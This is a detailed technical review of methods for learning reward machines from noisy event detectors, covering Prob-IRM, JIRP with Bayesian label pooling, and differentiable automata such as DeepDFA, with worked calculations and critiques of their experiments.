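Prob-IRM starts with a machine that never leaves u0 and alternates between training the policy and revising the machine. In each round, the agent collects a batch of 32,768 steps, enough for at least 65 Coffee episodes, which last at most 500 steps each. An episode ends when the environment ends it, time runs out, or the beliefs in uA and uR add up to at least 0.5. The agent then updates its policy with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks to act, and Prob-IRM checks whether the machine still fits.

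The check uses the cross-entropy between the final belief and the known outcome, which is −log q. Prob-IRM averages this cross-entropy over all episodes since the last revision and searches for a new machine if the average exceeds 0.6, which means the geometric mean of q is below 0.55.

The search uses a linear score and the check uses a logarithmic one, so the same machine can do well on one and badly on the other. With the 0.99 sensors, a missed coffee detection gives the true machine a q of 0.00018 and a cross-entropy of 8.6. One such episode in 14 is enough to trigger a new search, even if the machine explains the others perfectly. In the search, the same episode contributes at most its ten samples. A machine can also pass the check while giving a probability of only 0.01 to one outcome in ten, because its average cross-entropy is 0.46 if it predicts the rest with near certainty. With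 perfect sensors, a mismatch gives q = 0 and an infinite cross-entropy, so a single mismatch would trigger a search, as in ISA.

Even the true machine can fail the check. Suppose every episode reaches the office after one coffee detection with a calibrated probability p, and the office detector is perfect. The true machine's average cross-entropy then equals the uncertainty that remains in the detection:

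| Probability of the coffee detection | Average cross-entropy of the true machine | Triggers a search at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes |

Parac and colleagues tested confidence levels of 0.8 and above, where a threshold of 0.6 does not trigger a new search once the true machine has been found. With weaker detectors, the same threshold could trigger searches indefinitely.

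Prob-IRM reinitializes the policy when it learns a new machine, so an unnecessary revision makes the agent learn to act again. Two safeguards limit this harm. A warm-up period requires a minimum number of episodes between revisions, and Prob-IRM replaces the current machine only if the new one has a strictly better ILASP score on the same examples.

### Examples from the previous machine

Once the agent follows a machine, examples of routes it no longer takes become rare. A learner that has to explain every trace would keep them anyway, but Prob-IRM could treat them as noise. It therefore generates extra examples from the machine that the agent is using:

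1. List every path from u0 to uA or uR as a sequence of edge conditions.
2. List every subsequence of each path.
3. Turn each subsequence into a trace by choosing the smallest label that satisfies each condition, and record the machine's own verdict as the outcome.

In VisitABCD, the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, the machine also has edges for squares that contain both A and B, or both C and D. One path has the conditions "A and B", "C and not D", "D". Leaving out the last condition gives the trace ⟨{A, B}, {C}⟩, which the machine classifies as incomplete.

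These examples contain no new evidence from the environment. If a machine wrongly rewards going from A to the office, it generates ⟨{A}, {office}⟩ as a goal trace, which makes the mistake harder to correct. The score gate also favors the current machine, because it compares machines on a store that includes these examples.

The weight of 0.25 limits this effect but may not make it small. In the published algorithm, the learner generates the examples again at the end of every episode and never removes old ones. VisitABCD's four paths have 32 subsequences in total. At 0.25 each, they count as much as eight sampled traces, while the episode itself supplies ten, before accounting for prefixes and class weights.

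### Which settings matter

Parac and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time. Besides Coffee, they used CoffeeMail and RGBC. In CoffeeMail, the agent must get coffee and mail in either order and then go to the office. In RGBC, which takes place in WaterWorld, the agent is a ball floating among moving colored balls and must touch a red, a green, a blue and a cyan one in that order.

| Change | Task | Effect on the agents' returns |
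|---|---|---|
| Relearning threshold anywhere from 0 to 2 | CoffeeMail | Little difference |
| Penalty budget of 100 or 200 | CoffeeMail | Agents did not solve the task reliably |
| Higher penalty budgets | CoffeeMail | Better, but more varied |
| No class weights | Coffee | Slower and less stable learning |
| No examples from the previous machine | RGBC, 80% confidence | Much slower learning |
| No shaping reward | Coffee | Slower learning, slightly lower returns |

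The threshold probably matters little. A threshold of 0 triggers a search whenever the warm-up period is over, but the score gate rejects machines that don't improve the score.

Class weights help because an agent that moves at random breaks decorations far more often than it completes the task. Without the weights, the first machine encoded only that decorations lead to failure. The agent then avoided decorations, so later episodes included more successes and the machine could improve, but this took longer than with the weights.

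With a budget of 100, a machine as long as the Coffee machine would incur a penalty equal to a fifth of all the weight in the store, so the search returns smaller machines that leave out part of the task. Parac and colleagues chose a default of 3,200 because it was the smallest budget at which ILASP consistently finished within its 60-minute limit, so the default reflects the solver's speed as well as the quality of the machines.

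Each of these experiments used a single task and measured returns rather than whether the machine was correct. Parac and colleagues also chose their settings by random search on Coffee and used the same settings for every other task.

The time spent searching for machines depends heavily on the task. These are ILASP's average shares of the total training time:

| Task | 100% confidence | 90% confidence | 80% confidence |
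|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| CoffeeMail | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% |
| VisitABCD | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% |
| RGB (red, green, blue) | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.40% |
| RG-B (green after red, blue at any time) | 1.38% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| RGBC | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% |

In the worst VisitABCD run at 80% confidence, ILASP took 75% of the running time. Parac and colleagues say that the time spent in ILASP generally rises with noise, but it did not in RG-B, and in RGBC it was lower at 90% confidence than with perfect sensors. They say searches can be long partly because the store keeps growing during training and partly because of how ILASP guarantees the best score. It raises a score limit step by step until it finds a machine within the limit. Noisy examples that no reasonable machine can explain raise the best achievable score, so the search takes more steps.

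Sampling also makes long tasks harder to learn. If the detector reports each required event with 80% confidence, a sample from a successful episode keeps all n events with a probability of about 0.8ⁿ, even if every detection was correct. This is 51% for three events, 41% for four and 33% for five. When Parac and colleagues gave agents tasks that required visiting more and more locations, performance was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. They attribute this to a shortage of error-free goal traces.

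### Cyclic relearning

The guarantee that ISA eventually stops revising its machine depends on ISA never dropping a trace it has explained. Prob-IRM can drop old traces, and Parac and colleagues show that it can therefore alternate between two wrong machines forever, even with perfect labels.

In their example, the task is to visit either A or B. The agent can only go left to A or right to B, and it alternates between them. The penalty budget is 10 and an edge costs 6. A machine that accepts only A costs 6 plus the weight of the B examples, and a machine that accepts only B costs 6 plus the weight of the A examples. The correct machine needs two edges and costs 12. The two weights add up to 10, so the smaller one is never above 5, and one of the wrong machines always costs 11 or less. Which of them is cheaper depends on which location the agent has visited more often:

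| Relearning | Machine learned | Episodes ending at A | Episodes ending at B | Weights of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts A | 1 | 0 | 10 and none |
| 2 | accepts B | 1 | 2 | 3 and 7 |
| 3 | accepts A | 3 | 2 | 6 and 4 |
| 4 | accepts B | 3 | 4 | 4 and 6 |
| 10 | accepts B | 15 | 19 | 4 and 6 |
| 100 | accepts B | 1.24 billion | 1.52 billion | 4 and 6 |

Episodes that agree with the current machine don't trigger a search, so after each revision only the other location's count grows. The machine switches when that location reaches 55% of all episodes, because the weights then round to 6 and 4. The store has to grow by about 22% between switches, so the hundredth revision takes billions of episodes.

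Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice because of this growth and because trained agents settle on a narrow set of routes. That seems right, but by the same arithmetic the correct machine scores worse at every store size, so an agent that stopped cycling would still have a machine that recognizes only half of the task. The default budget makes this more practical problem much rarer. An additional edge with one condition adds 3 to the total that the learner minimizes, so if the three outcomes share the budget equally, the learner adds an edge for a separate route to success once more than about one success in 350 uses it. An infinite budget would restore ISA's guarantee, but the method would then be unable to handle noisy labels, as ISA is.

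### When one event always comes first

Prob-IRM also shares a weakness with other methods that look for small machines. In a building where every route to the office passes the coffee machine, the search selects a machine with the single condition "office" over the longer correct one. Parac and colleagues call this overgeneralization, because the shorter machine also accepts sequences that the environment can't produce. The prefixes don't prevent this, since the shorter machine correctly classifies ⟨{coffee}⟩ as incomplete too.

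With noisy detectors, the omission can cause errors even in that building. Suppose the office sensor fires falsely before the agent has reached the coffee machine, giving the office a probability of 0.48. Under the machine with one condition, the belief in uA immediately rises to 0.48, whereas it stays close to zero under the correct machine, which is almost certainly still in u0.

Parac and colleagues point out that noise can also help the learner find the missing condition. Suppose the coffee and office sensors later fire correctly and the episode ends in success. About 15% of its samples will be ⟨{office}, {coffee}, {office}⟩, because all three detections must be sampled as true (0.48 × 0.65 × 0.48). The machine with one condition accepts at the first label, so it covers neither these samples nor their prefix ⟨{office}⟩, which the store holds as an incomplete trace. The correct machine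 covers both. This help comes from sequences that never happened, so a learner with better detectors or a more accurate prior would get less of it.

A more deliberate solution would generate negative examples, which are sequences that the candidate machine accepts but the environment can't produce. Parac and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues that generates these sequences up to a chosen length and repeats the learning until none remain. The right length depends on the task, and Parac and colleagues expect that a general solution may need an explicit model of which events cause or enable others.

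## Refining the label estimates before inferring the machine

Prob-IRM calculates each soft label from a single sensor reading. But an agent in OfficeWorld crosses the same squares thousands of times, and the coffee machine doesn't move between episodes, so a learner can also pool readings across visits. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*. They use probabilities only to estimate which propositions hold on each square, then round the estimates to hard labels and infer the machine with a method that assumes perfect labels.

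### JIRP, the learner underneath

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) developed that method, JIRP, in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Like ISA, it stores counterexamples and looks for the smallest machine that fits them all. However, it compares rewards instead of outcomes, so a trace is a counterexample if the machine's rewards differ from the observed ones at any step. If only success is rewarded, failed and unfinished episodes both give zero reward. JIRP can then learn the effect of obstacles only from episodes in which the agent hits one, still brings the coffee to the office and receives no reward.

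JIRP searches for a reward machine with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, JIRP builds a formula that has a solution only if some machine with k states reproduces every stored reward sequence. The first solution gives the transitions of a smallest machine.

The agent learns its policy by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward to expect from each action on each square. JIRP keeps one table per machine state and updates all of them at every step, because it can compute what the machine would have done from each state. From one step onto the office square, the agent therefore learns what reward to expect there both with and without coffee.

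With perfect labels, JIRP learned the best policy for a simulated driving task within 100,000 steps, while Q-learning with a record of which labels had occurred received almost no reward in two million steps. Xu and colleagues also describe a faster, approximate search, but unlike JIRP, it isn't guaranteed to find the right machine.

### Pooling the readings from one square

Verginis and colleagues store a probability for every pair of square and proposition and update it by Bayes' rule after each reading. Each updated probability becomes the prior for the next reading.

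Suppose a square has a prior probability of 0.5 of containing coffee, and the sensor is right 80% of the time whether or not coffee is there. Each detection multiplies the odds of coffee by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each reading without a detection divides them by 4. After one, two and three detections the odds are 4, 16 and 64, so the probability of coffee is 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98. If the fourth reading has no detection, the probability falls back to 0.94. Later readings can therefore cancel out errors in the label estimate, whereas once a false detection has moved the machine-state belief to u1, the belief stays there.

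Rounding the label probabilities does less harm after they are refined than before. In OfficeWorld, a single office detection from the 0.99 sensor gives a probability of only 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. A second detection on the same square raises the probability to 0.99.

The belief depends only on how many readings there were of each kind, not on their order. Verginis and colleagues found their formula too complex to prove that the belief approaches the truth after many readings. They instead plotted the formula for 500 random pairs of error rates in each of four cases. The belief approaches the truth if the sensor fires at different rates when the proposition is true and when it is false, because each reading then moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth on average. If the two rates are equal, the readings don't change the belief.

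Getting every label right takes many readings, because there are many labels. The office grid in these experiments has 108 squares and four propositions, which makes 432 entries. With the 80% sensor and a prior of 0.5, rounding amounts to a majority vote:

| Readings per square | Chance that an entry is wrong | Wrong entries expected | Chance that all 432 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 86 | about 0 |
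| 5 | 5.8% | 25 | about 0 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 31 | 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% |

In the algorithm as published, the agent receives a reading about every square at every step, so it collects 31 readings of each square in 31 steps. With a sensor that reports only on the agent's own square, collecting as many would take at least 3,348 steps, and far more once the agent keeps to a few routes.

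### Two beliefs and a restart

If the labels changed while JIRP was running, the stored traces would mix old and new labels and might contradict each other. The algorithm therefore keeps a reference belief, which supplies the hard labels for the stored traces, the machine and the Q-learning through a cutoff at 0.5, and a running belief, which it updates with each new reading. After every episode, it compares the two by summing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, over all squares and propositions. If the sum reaches a threshold, the running belief becomes the new reference, and the algorithm discards the machine, the stored traces and the Q-values.

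In the experiments, this threshold was 0.00001, which is so strict that the learner can start again even when no hard label has changed. For example, a change from 0.50 to 0.51 in a single entry gives a divergence of about 0.00005. Comparing the rounded labels would avoid these restarts. The learner could also keep its traces and relabel them if it stored the squares the agent visited. In practice, the waste was small because beliefs settled early and the reference changed only one to seven times per run on average.

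### When no machine fits the estimated labels

While the label estimate is wrong, JIRP may be searching for a machine that doesn't exist. Verginis and colleagues give an example on a grid of two rows and five columns. Coffee is in the second square of the top row. In the bottom row, the second and third squares are obstacles and the fourth is the office. The estimate is correct except for a false obstacle in the fourth square of the top row.

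From the coffee, the agent can go right twice and then down to the office, which earns the reward. It can also go right, down onto a real obstacle, and right to the office, which earns nothing. Under the estimated labels, both routes have the label sequence "coffee, nothing, obstacle, office", so no deterministic machine can reward one and not the other.

A machine can adapt to some errors in the label estimate, because an error recurs on every visit to the same square. For example, if the task is to bring coffee or water to the office and the estimate mistakes the water for coffee, the machine "coffee, then office" still reproduces every reward. But it will fail as soon as someone repairs the sensor.

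The learner can cap the number of states and stored traces and fall back on its last valid machine, which keeps the search from running forever. This requires an upper bound on the size of the true machine. In the floor-plan experiments, the caps were 4 states and 20 traces. Machines with more than 7 states took unreasonably long to infer.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows, and that it finds a machine equivalent to the true one on every label sequence the agent can produce. The theorem has two conditions:

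1. After some finite number of episodes, the rounded labels are correct on every square.
2. Each episode lasts at least 2^(|M|+1) × (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states.

The first condition assumes the hard part of the proof. The rest is essentially JIRP's proof, which has the same bound on episode length. That bound grows extremely fast with the number of squares in the grid. With ten squares and a machine with four states, it is 10,239 steps. With 108 squares, it is about 3 × 10^33, while the experiments capped episodes at 400 to 2,000 steps. Episodes as long as the bound are sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm can work with shorter ones, as it did in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain why it did.

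### The experiments

The largest test used floor plans from HouseExpo, a collection of indoor layouts. The agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen, and the propositions were room types. Verginis and colleagues trained it five times on each of 75 plans, with different sensors:

| Sensor's firing probabilities | Steps until half of the runs succeeded | Steps until three quarters did | Belief updates per run |
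|---|---|---|---|
| From a neural network, redrawn every episode | 44,400 | 95,800 | 1.6 |
| From the same network, drawn once | 48,900 | 109,600 | 2.8 |
| Random, between 0.1 and 0.9 | 40,100 | 103,000 | 3.7 |
| Random, between 0.4 and 0.5 | 45,700 | 107,800 | 6.6 |
| Random labels, never updated | 189,900 | 500,000 (the limit) | none |

Sensor quality hardly mattered, even when the sensor was nearly useless. A sensor that fires 50% of the time when a proposition is true and 40% of the time when it is false typically gives odds of about 60 to 1 for the truth after 200 readings. An agent that gets a reading for every square at every step collects 200 readings of each square within one episode, long before it has learned to act.

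The last row leaves out 12 plans on which the search for a machine took too long. On the other plans, half of the runs succeeded with labels that were random throughout, so success on this task is weak evidence that the labels or the machine were right. On seven plans of a harder task with rooms to avoid, training without updates never produced a machine. With updates, half of the runs succeeded within 122,200 to 146,700 steps.

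In the office grid, the agent had to fetch coffee, then mail, and reach the office without touching an obstacle. Half of the ten runs succeeded after 740,000 to 820,000 steps, depending on the sensor. In a third world, based on crafting, the agent had to build stairs in five stages, and half of the runs succeeded after 1.2 to 1.8 million steps. Plain Q-learning and a deep Q-network failed in both worlds. Both methods used random labels that they never updated, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the machine and how much from better labels.

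The test conditions were favorable. In every setting, the simulation drew the readings from the same error rates that it gave to the learner, with fresh errors each time. In the office grid, the learner therefore inverted the readings of the "false" sensor, which was wrong every time, and succeeded after the same median number of steps as with a perfect sensor, 776,000. No experiment gave the learner wrong error rates or used a real detector. No baseline thresholded single readings or kept the probabilities during inference, so the results don't show whether pooling beats either approach.

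### Repeated mistakes and continuous states

Pooling works only if the agent can recognize a square when it returns and the sensor's errors are independent across visits. If a classifier repeats its mistake on the same image, it inflates the estimate for that square just as it inflates the machine-state belief. Further visits then leave the learner at the first row of the table of readings, with about 86 wrong labels, and make each mistake harder to correct. After 50 identical false detections, the learner needs about 50 contrary readings from a better angle to return to even odds.

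Continuous states cause a different problem, because the update depends on repeated visits and an agent that moves freely almost never returns to exactly the same state. Parac and colleagues also see this as the main obstacle to using the update in continuous spaces. Verginis and colleagues suggest grouping states in which the same propositions hold, but this requires the labels that the learner is trying to find. A grid laid over the space would avoid this circularity, but some cells would contain both coffee machine and corridor. In WaterWorld, where the balls move, a map of fixed positions would go out of date immediately. Verginis and colleagues leave propositions that change over time to future work.

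### Choosing between the two routes

Refining the labels first is better when the environment is small and fixed, the agent can locate itself, and the sensor's errors are independent with known rates. The remaining uncertainty is then close to zero, and a search over hard labels needs no penalties or sampled traces. Keeping the uncertainty in the inference step is better when situations rarely repeat, or when repeated observations don't resolve the uncertainty.

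A hybrid could also use the map of labels to avoid counting the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose a detector always gives coffee a probability of 0.65 on one square, the office detector is perfect, and 100 episodes go from that square to the office and succeed. If each episode counts as separate evidence, the true reward machine has a likelihood of 0.65^100, which is practically zero. But the coffee machine is either there or not for all 100 episodes, so the correct likelihood is 0.65. A learner could account for this by sampling whole maps, drawing once per square and proposition for the entire store of traces. Parac and colleagues mention that the two approaches could be combined, but they did not try it.

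### Learning the labels and the machine together

More recent methods don't use event detectors. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) use only rewards to train both a neural network that turns positions or images into symbols and the machine that reads those symbols. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially on tasks with items to avoid. They gave the method the correct number of symbols, five, and compared only training rewards, so the results don't show whether it found the true machine.

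Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, don't need rewards either. Their learner observes how a trained agent behaves. If the agent heads for the office from a corridor square after one history and for the coffee machine from the same square after another, the two histories must have left the reward machine in different states. The learner then solves a single SAT problem to find a label for each square and a machine that together lead every such pair of histories to different machine states. They prove that histories of up to |S| × u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For 108 squares and four machine states, that is 1,728 steps. The method requires a finite set of environment states and knowledge of the agent's action probabilities, which in practice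 have to be estimated from many demonstrations.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) drops the labelling function. The conditions on the machine's edges are formulas over the raw observations, and the paper reports the same results as with ordinary reward machines.

The methods of Dewidar, Umili, and Shehab and their colleagues learn symbols without names, so they are vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts, such as using one symbol for both coffee and mail. The method of Verginis and colleagues avoids these shortcuts because rewards never change its label estimates. For the same reason, it can't use a successful episode to correct a sensor that always misses the coffee.

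## Training a differentiable automaton on soft labels

A differentiable automaton gives each transition a probability, which gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can raise or lower a little at a time. ILASP and SAT solvers compare machines in which each state and label lead to one definite next state, and gradient descent can't train these because a definite transition can't change slightly. A differentiable automaton also reads soft labels directly, without sampling or thresholding. Most of the work described here builds on *DeepDFA*, which Umili and Capobianco published in 2024.

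### The machine as a set of matrices

DeepDFA gives every symbol its own matrix. A symbol stands for a whole label, and exactly one symbol occurs at each step. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine moves from state i to state j when it reads the symbol, so each row adds up to 1. A state vector holds the probability of being in each state. It starts with 1 for the first state and changes at every step by one rule:

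new state vector = sum over all symbols of (probability of the symbol) × (old state vector × matrix of the symbol)

Suppose a half-trained machine with three states is in state 1, and the detector gives coffee a probability of 0.65 and "nothing" 0.35. Only the first row of each matrix matters at this step:

| Symbol | Probability | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
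| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The new probability of state 2 is 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.49, and the full vector is (0.41, 0.49, 0.10). This calculation is the same as the belief update for a known machine, except that training can change the transitions. With the Coffee machine's own rows, (0, 1, 0) for coffee and (1, 0, 0) for nothing, the same step gives (0.35, 0.65, 0).

An output layer turns the state vector into a prediction. In the 2024 version, each state has a trainable probability of accepting. Neural Reward Machines, the version that Umili and colleagues built for reinforcement learning, has a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each possible reward. A learner of reward machines could use three columns, for success, failure and neither. If the rows for the three states are (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the vector above gives a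 probability of 0.15 for success, 0.08 for failure and 0.77 for neither. If the episode is still running, the loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26. Minimizing this cross-entropy loss maximizes the log-likelihood of the outcomes.

The effect of a transition on the probability of the observed outcome is the product of the belief in the old state, the probability of the symbol, and the chance of reaching the observed outcome from the new state. Within each row, training raises the weights of transitions to states with a higher chance than the row's average and lowers the others.

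### Sharpening the rows

The trainable numbers behind each row can take any value. A softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each number by a temperature, exponentiating it and rescaling the row to add up to 1. A low temperature pushes the largest entry towards 1 and the others towards 0:

| Temperature | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
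| 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

Umili and Capobianco lower the temperature gradually during training, which they call temperature annealing. The temperature starts at 1, because starting low can prevent the machine from learning properly. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they multiply it by 0.999. They warn that keeping the temperature at 1 throughout training and rounding the rows at the end may not work, since the rounded machine differs from the trained one.

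Their temperature schedule sharpens the rows very little by itself. Training lasts at most 200 epochs, so the temperature falls only to 0.999^200, or about 0.82, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Reaching the stated minimum of 0.00001 would take about 11,500 epochs. The rows must therefore become sharp mainly because the trainable numbers grow apart. Umili and Capobianco report that the continuous and rounded machines already had the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8, roughly where their training ended.

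### Learning the machine with given symbols

The 2024 experiments are the closest to the problem of inferring a reward machine, since the symbols are given and the machine is unknown. Umili and Capobianco generated strings of symbols and labeled each by whether a target automaton accepted it. They trained on strings of up to 30 symbols (50 for the largest automata) and tested on strings three times as long. The targets were the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark whose automata have two to five states, and random automata with 10 to 30 states.

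The experiments compared DeepDFA with three other methods. DFA-Inductor is a SAT-based program that finds the smallest automaton consistent with every string. L* extraction trains an ordinary recurrent network, then derives an automaton from it. DFA-Generator also trains an automaton-shaped network, but without DeepDFA's softmax, whose outputs approach discrete values.

On the Tomita languages, DeepDFA and DFA-Inductor both reached 100% accuracy with the correct number of states. Then Umili and Capobianco flipped the accept-or-reject label of 1% of the training strings. DeepDFA's results didn't change, while DFA-Inductor ran out of memory on five of the seven languages. On the other two, it found automata with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3. The results for random automata were:

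| States and symbols in the target | DeepDFA: accuracy | DeepDFA: time | DFA-Inductor: accuracy | DFA-Inductor: time | DeepDFA with 1% wrong outcomes: accuracy | DeepDFA with 1% wrong outcomes: states found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 100% | 52 s | 100% | 42 s | 93.6% | 11.5 |
| 10 and 3 | 100% | 43 s | 100% | 129 s | 95.1% | 37.2 |
| 20 and 2 | 100% | 49 s | 100% | 245 s | 99.6% | 14.7 |
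| 20 and 3 | 99.9% | 55 s | 100% | 857 s | 96.0% | 34.9 |
| 30 and 2 | 100% | 988 s | out of memory | – | 99.6% | 22.6 |
| 30 and 3 | 100% | 866 s | out of memory | – | 98.7% | 55.1 |

The accuracies without wrong outcomes are averages over the best five of ten runs, so they show what DeepDFA can achieve with restarts rather than in a single run. Choosing the best runs is legitimate if the learner can identify them from held-out traces, but it takes ten runs instead of one. The times also come from different hardware, a graphics card for DeepDFA and a processor for DFA-Inductor.

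These conditions differ from those of the reward-machine problem in two ways. The training sets were almost perfectly balanced between accepted and rejected strings, whereas an untrained agent rarely succeeds. The errors were in the outcomes, which a reward-machine learner is assumed to know with certainty.

In one further experiment, Umili and Capobianco added noise to the symbols themselves. They represented each symbol in the Tomita training strings as a vector with a 1 for the symbol that occurred and 0 elsewhere, plus Gaussian noise in every entry. DeepDFA received the noisy vectors, and DFA-Inductor received the definite symbol nearest to each vector. DeepDFA's accuracy was higher and fell more gradually as the noise increased.

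This comparison changed the learner as well as the labels. DFA-Inductor has to fit every string, so a few wrong symbols can ruin its result. DeepDFA might have done well even on rounded symbols, but the experiment did not include that run. The noisy vectors were also not calibrated probabilities, since adding Gaussian noise can turn a 1 into 1.2 or a 0 into −0.1.

### Poor local optima

Gradient descent can get stuck on a machine that no small change improves. Suppose the true task is "coffee, then office", but training has so far produced a machine in which the office leads to success from every state. The machine has a spare state that could record the coffee. Moving there on coffee improves the prediction only if the chance of the observed outcome differs between the spare state and the start state, and so far it doesn't. The gradient for the coffee transition is therefore zero. If the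 machine never enters the spare state, the gradient for that state's office transition is also zero, so both transitions would have to change together.

In practice, random starting values make the spare states slightly different, and training can increase those differences. This probably explains why DeepDFA needs far more states than the target has. With a target of 20 states, Umili and Capobianco tried between 10 and 120 and got the best results with 70 or more, which is at least 3.5 times the true number. Accuracy stayed high even at 120, and the automata they extracted still had close to the true number of states. The state count is the method's only structural setting, and these results suggest it's safer to set it too high than too low. The same 3.5 ratio would give the four-state Coffee machine 14 states, but whether that would be enough is untested.

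The temperature also affects how easily training can correct a wrong transition. A transition responds to training at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability, so a wrong transition hardly changes once p is close to 1. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.001 at p = 0.999.

### Blurred states forget

Training also has to keep information over long stretches in which nothing happens. Suppose a machine uses two states to record whether the agent has coffee, and on an empty label it stays where it is with probability s and switches to the other state with probability 1 − s. Each empty step multiplies the difference between "coffee" and "no coffee" by 2s − 1:

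| Probability of staying put | Memory left after 20 steps | Memory left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 67% | below 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.6% | 90% |

Coffee episodes can last 500 steps. Early in training, when the rows are blurred, the outcome at the end gives the learner almost no information about an event near the beginning. This is the vanishing-gradient problem of recurrent networks. Umili and Capobianco say that it affects DFA-Generator on automata with more than five states. DFA-Generator also reached its two-hour limit on nearly all the random automata.

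If waiting never advances the task, a learner can avoid the problem by fixing the empty label's matrix to the identity. Prob-IRM achieves something similar by deleting empty labels from its sampled traces. Some belief still leaks to other states at steps where no event occurs, but this leak comes from the detector, not the untrained machine.

### One symbol per step

DeepDFA assumes that exactly one symbol occurs at each step, so the symbol probabilities must add up to 1. Detectors for separate propositions don't guarantee this. When the 0.99 sensors for coffee and the office fire together, they give probabilities of 0.65 and 0.48, which add up to 1.13.

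If the two events can't coincide, the learner should calculate the symbol probabilities from the readings. Of the 108 squares in OfficeWorld, two have coffee, one is the office and 105 have neither. Multiplying each count by the chance that both sensors fire there gives 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 for coffee, 1 × 0.01 × 0.99 for the office and 105 × 0.01 × 0.01 for neither. After rescaling, coffee has a probability of 0.49, the office 0.25 and neither 0.26. Assuming one symbol per step rules out the impossible label {coffee, office}, which got 0.31 when the sensors were treated as independent.

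If propositions can co-occur, every combination needs its own symbol. Eight propositions give 256 symbols, and with 14 states the matrices have 256 × 14 × 14 = 50,176 entries. The 2026 paper on *DeepDFA* leaves out combinations that can't happen. In the surveillance videos of the CAVIAR dataset, nine propositions describe what two people are doing and whether they are close together. A person can't walk and run at once, so only 32 of the 512 combinations are possible.

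The paper used these 32 symbols to train an image classifier inside a known three-state automaton that recognizes whether two people are meeting, moving together or doing neither. The best average F1 score was 0.85, matching NeSyA, a method by Manginas and colleagues that keeps logical formulas on the automaton's edges and therefore needs no list of combinations. A transformer without the automaton scored 0.78. With only eight training videos and three test videos, the results varied considerably between runs, so the differences are uncertain.

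DeepDFA can learn the automaton, but it lacks NeSyA's formulas, which would suit reward machines better than a list of symbols. The 2026 paper compares DeepDFA, NeSyA and a fuzzy-logic method, and lists only DeepDFA as learnable.

A list of symbols has another disadvantage when the machine is learned. If a symbol never occurs in the traces, its probability is always zero, so training never changes its matrix, and rounding turns the matrix's random starting values into arbitrary transitions. For example, a machine trained in buildings where coffee and office never coincide could move to any state on {coffee, office}. ILASP's rules are safer because the machine stays in its current state unless a rule specifies a transition. A differentiable learner can have the same default if its starting values favor staying in the current state.

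### Reading off a discrete machine

Umili and Capobianco obtain an ordinary automaton by evaluating the trained matrices at the minimum temperature, which sets the largest entry in each row to 1 and the others to 0. They then use Hopcroft's algorithm to merge states that no sequence of symbols can distinguish. The half-trained machine in the first example would then move to state 2 on coffee and stay in state 1 on nothing. The probability it assigns to state 2 after the coffee detection would rise from 0.49 to 0.65.

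Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly if the rows are already sharp. The accuracies in the table of random automata are for the rounded machines, so with clean data rounding reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in the best runs. L* extraction lost more accuracy because it starts from a network that was not designed to be an automaton. For 30 states and three symbols, it produced automata that had 373 states on average and classified only 62% of the test strings correctly.

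Merging is less reliable than rounding. Hopcroft's algorithm only merges states that behave identically, so one wrong transition in a redundant copy of a state can keep the copy in the machine. This may be why DeepDFA ended up with 37 states for a target of 10 when 1% of the outcomes were wrong. That machine was still 95% accurate on the test strings, but it is much harder to read than the true one.

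Some rows stay blurred because blurring fits the data better. Suppose a detector reports coffee at 0.95 but is right only 65% of the time, and the agent then always reaches the office. The true machine predicts success with probability 0.95. A machine that moves to "coffee fetched" with probability 0.68 when it reads coffee predicts 0.95 × 0.68, or about 0.65, which matches the frequency. The blurred transition compensates for the detector's overconfidence. Rounding restores the correct transition but makes the predictions overconfident again, so the rounded machine has a lower likelihood than the blurred one.

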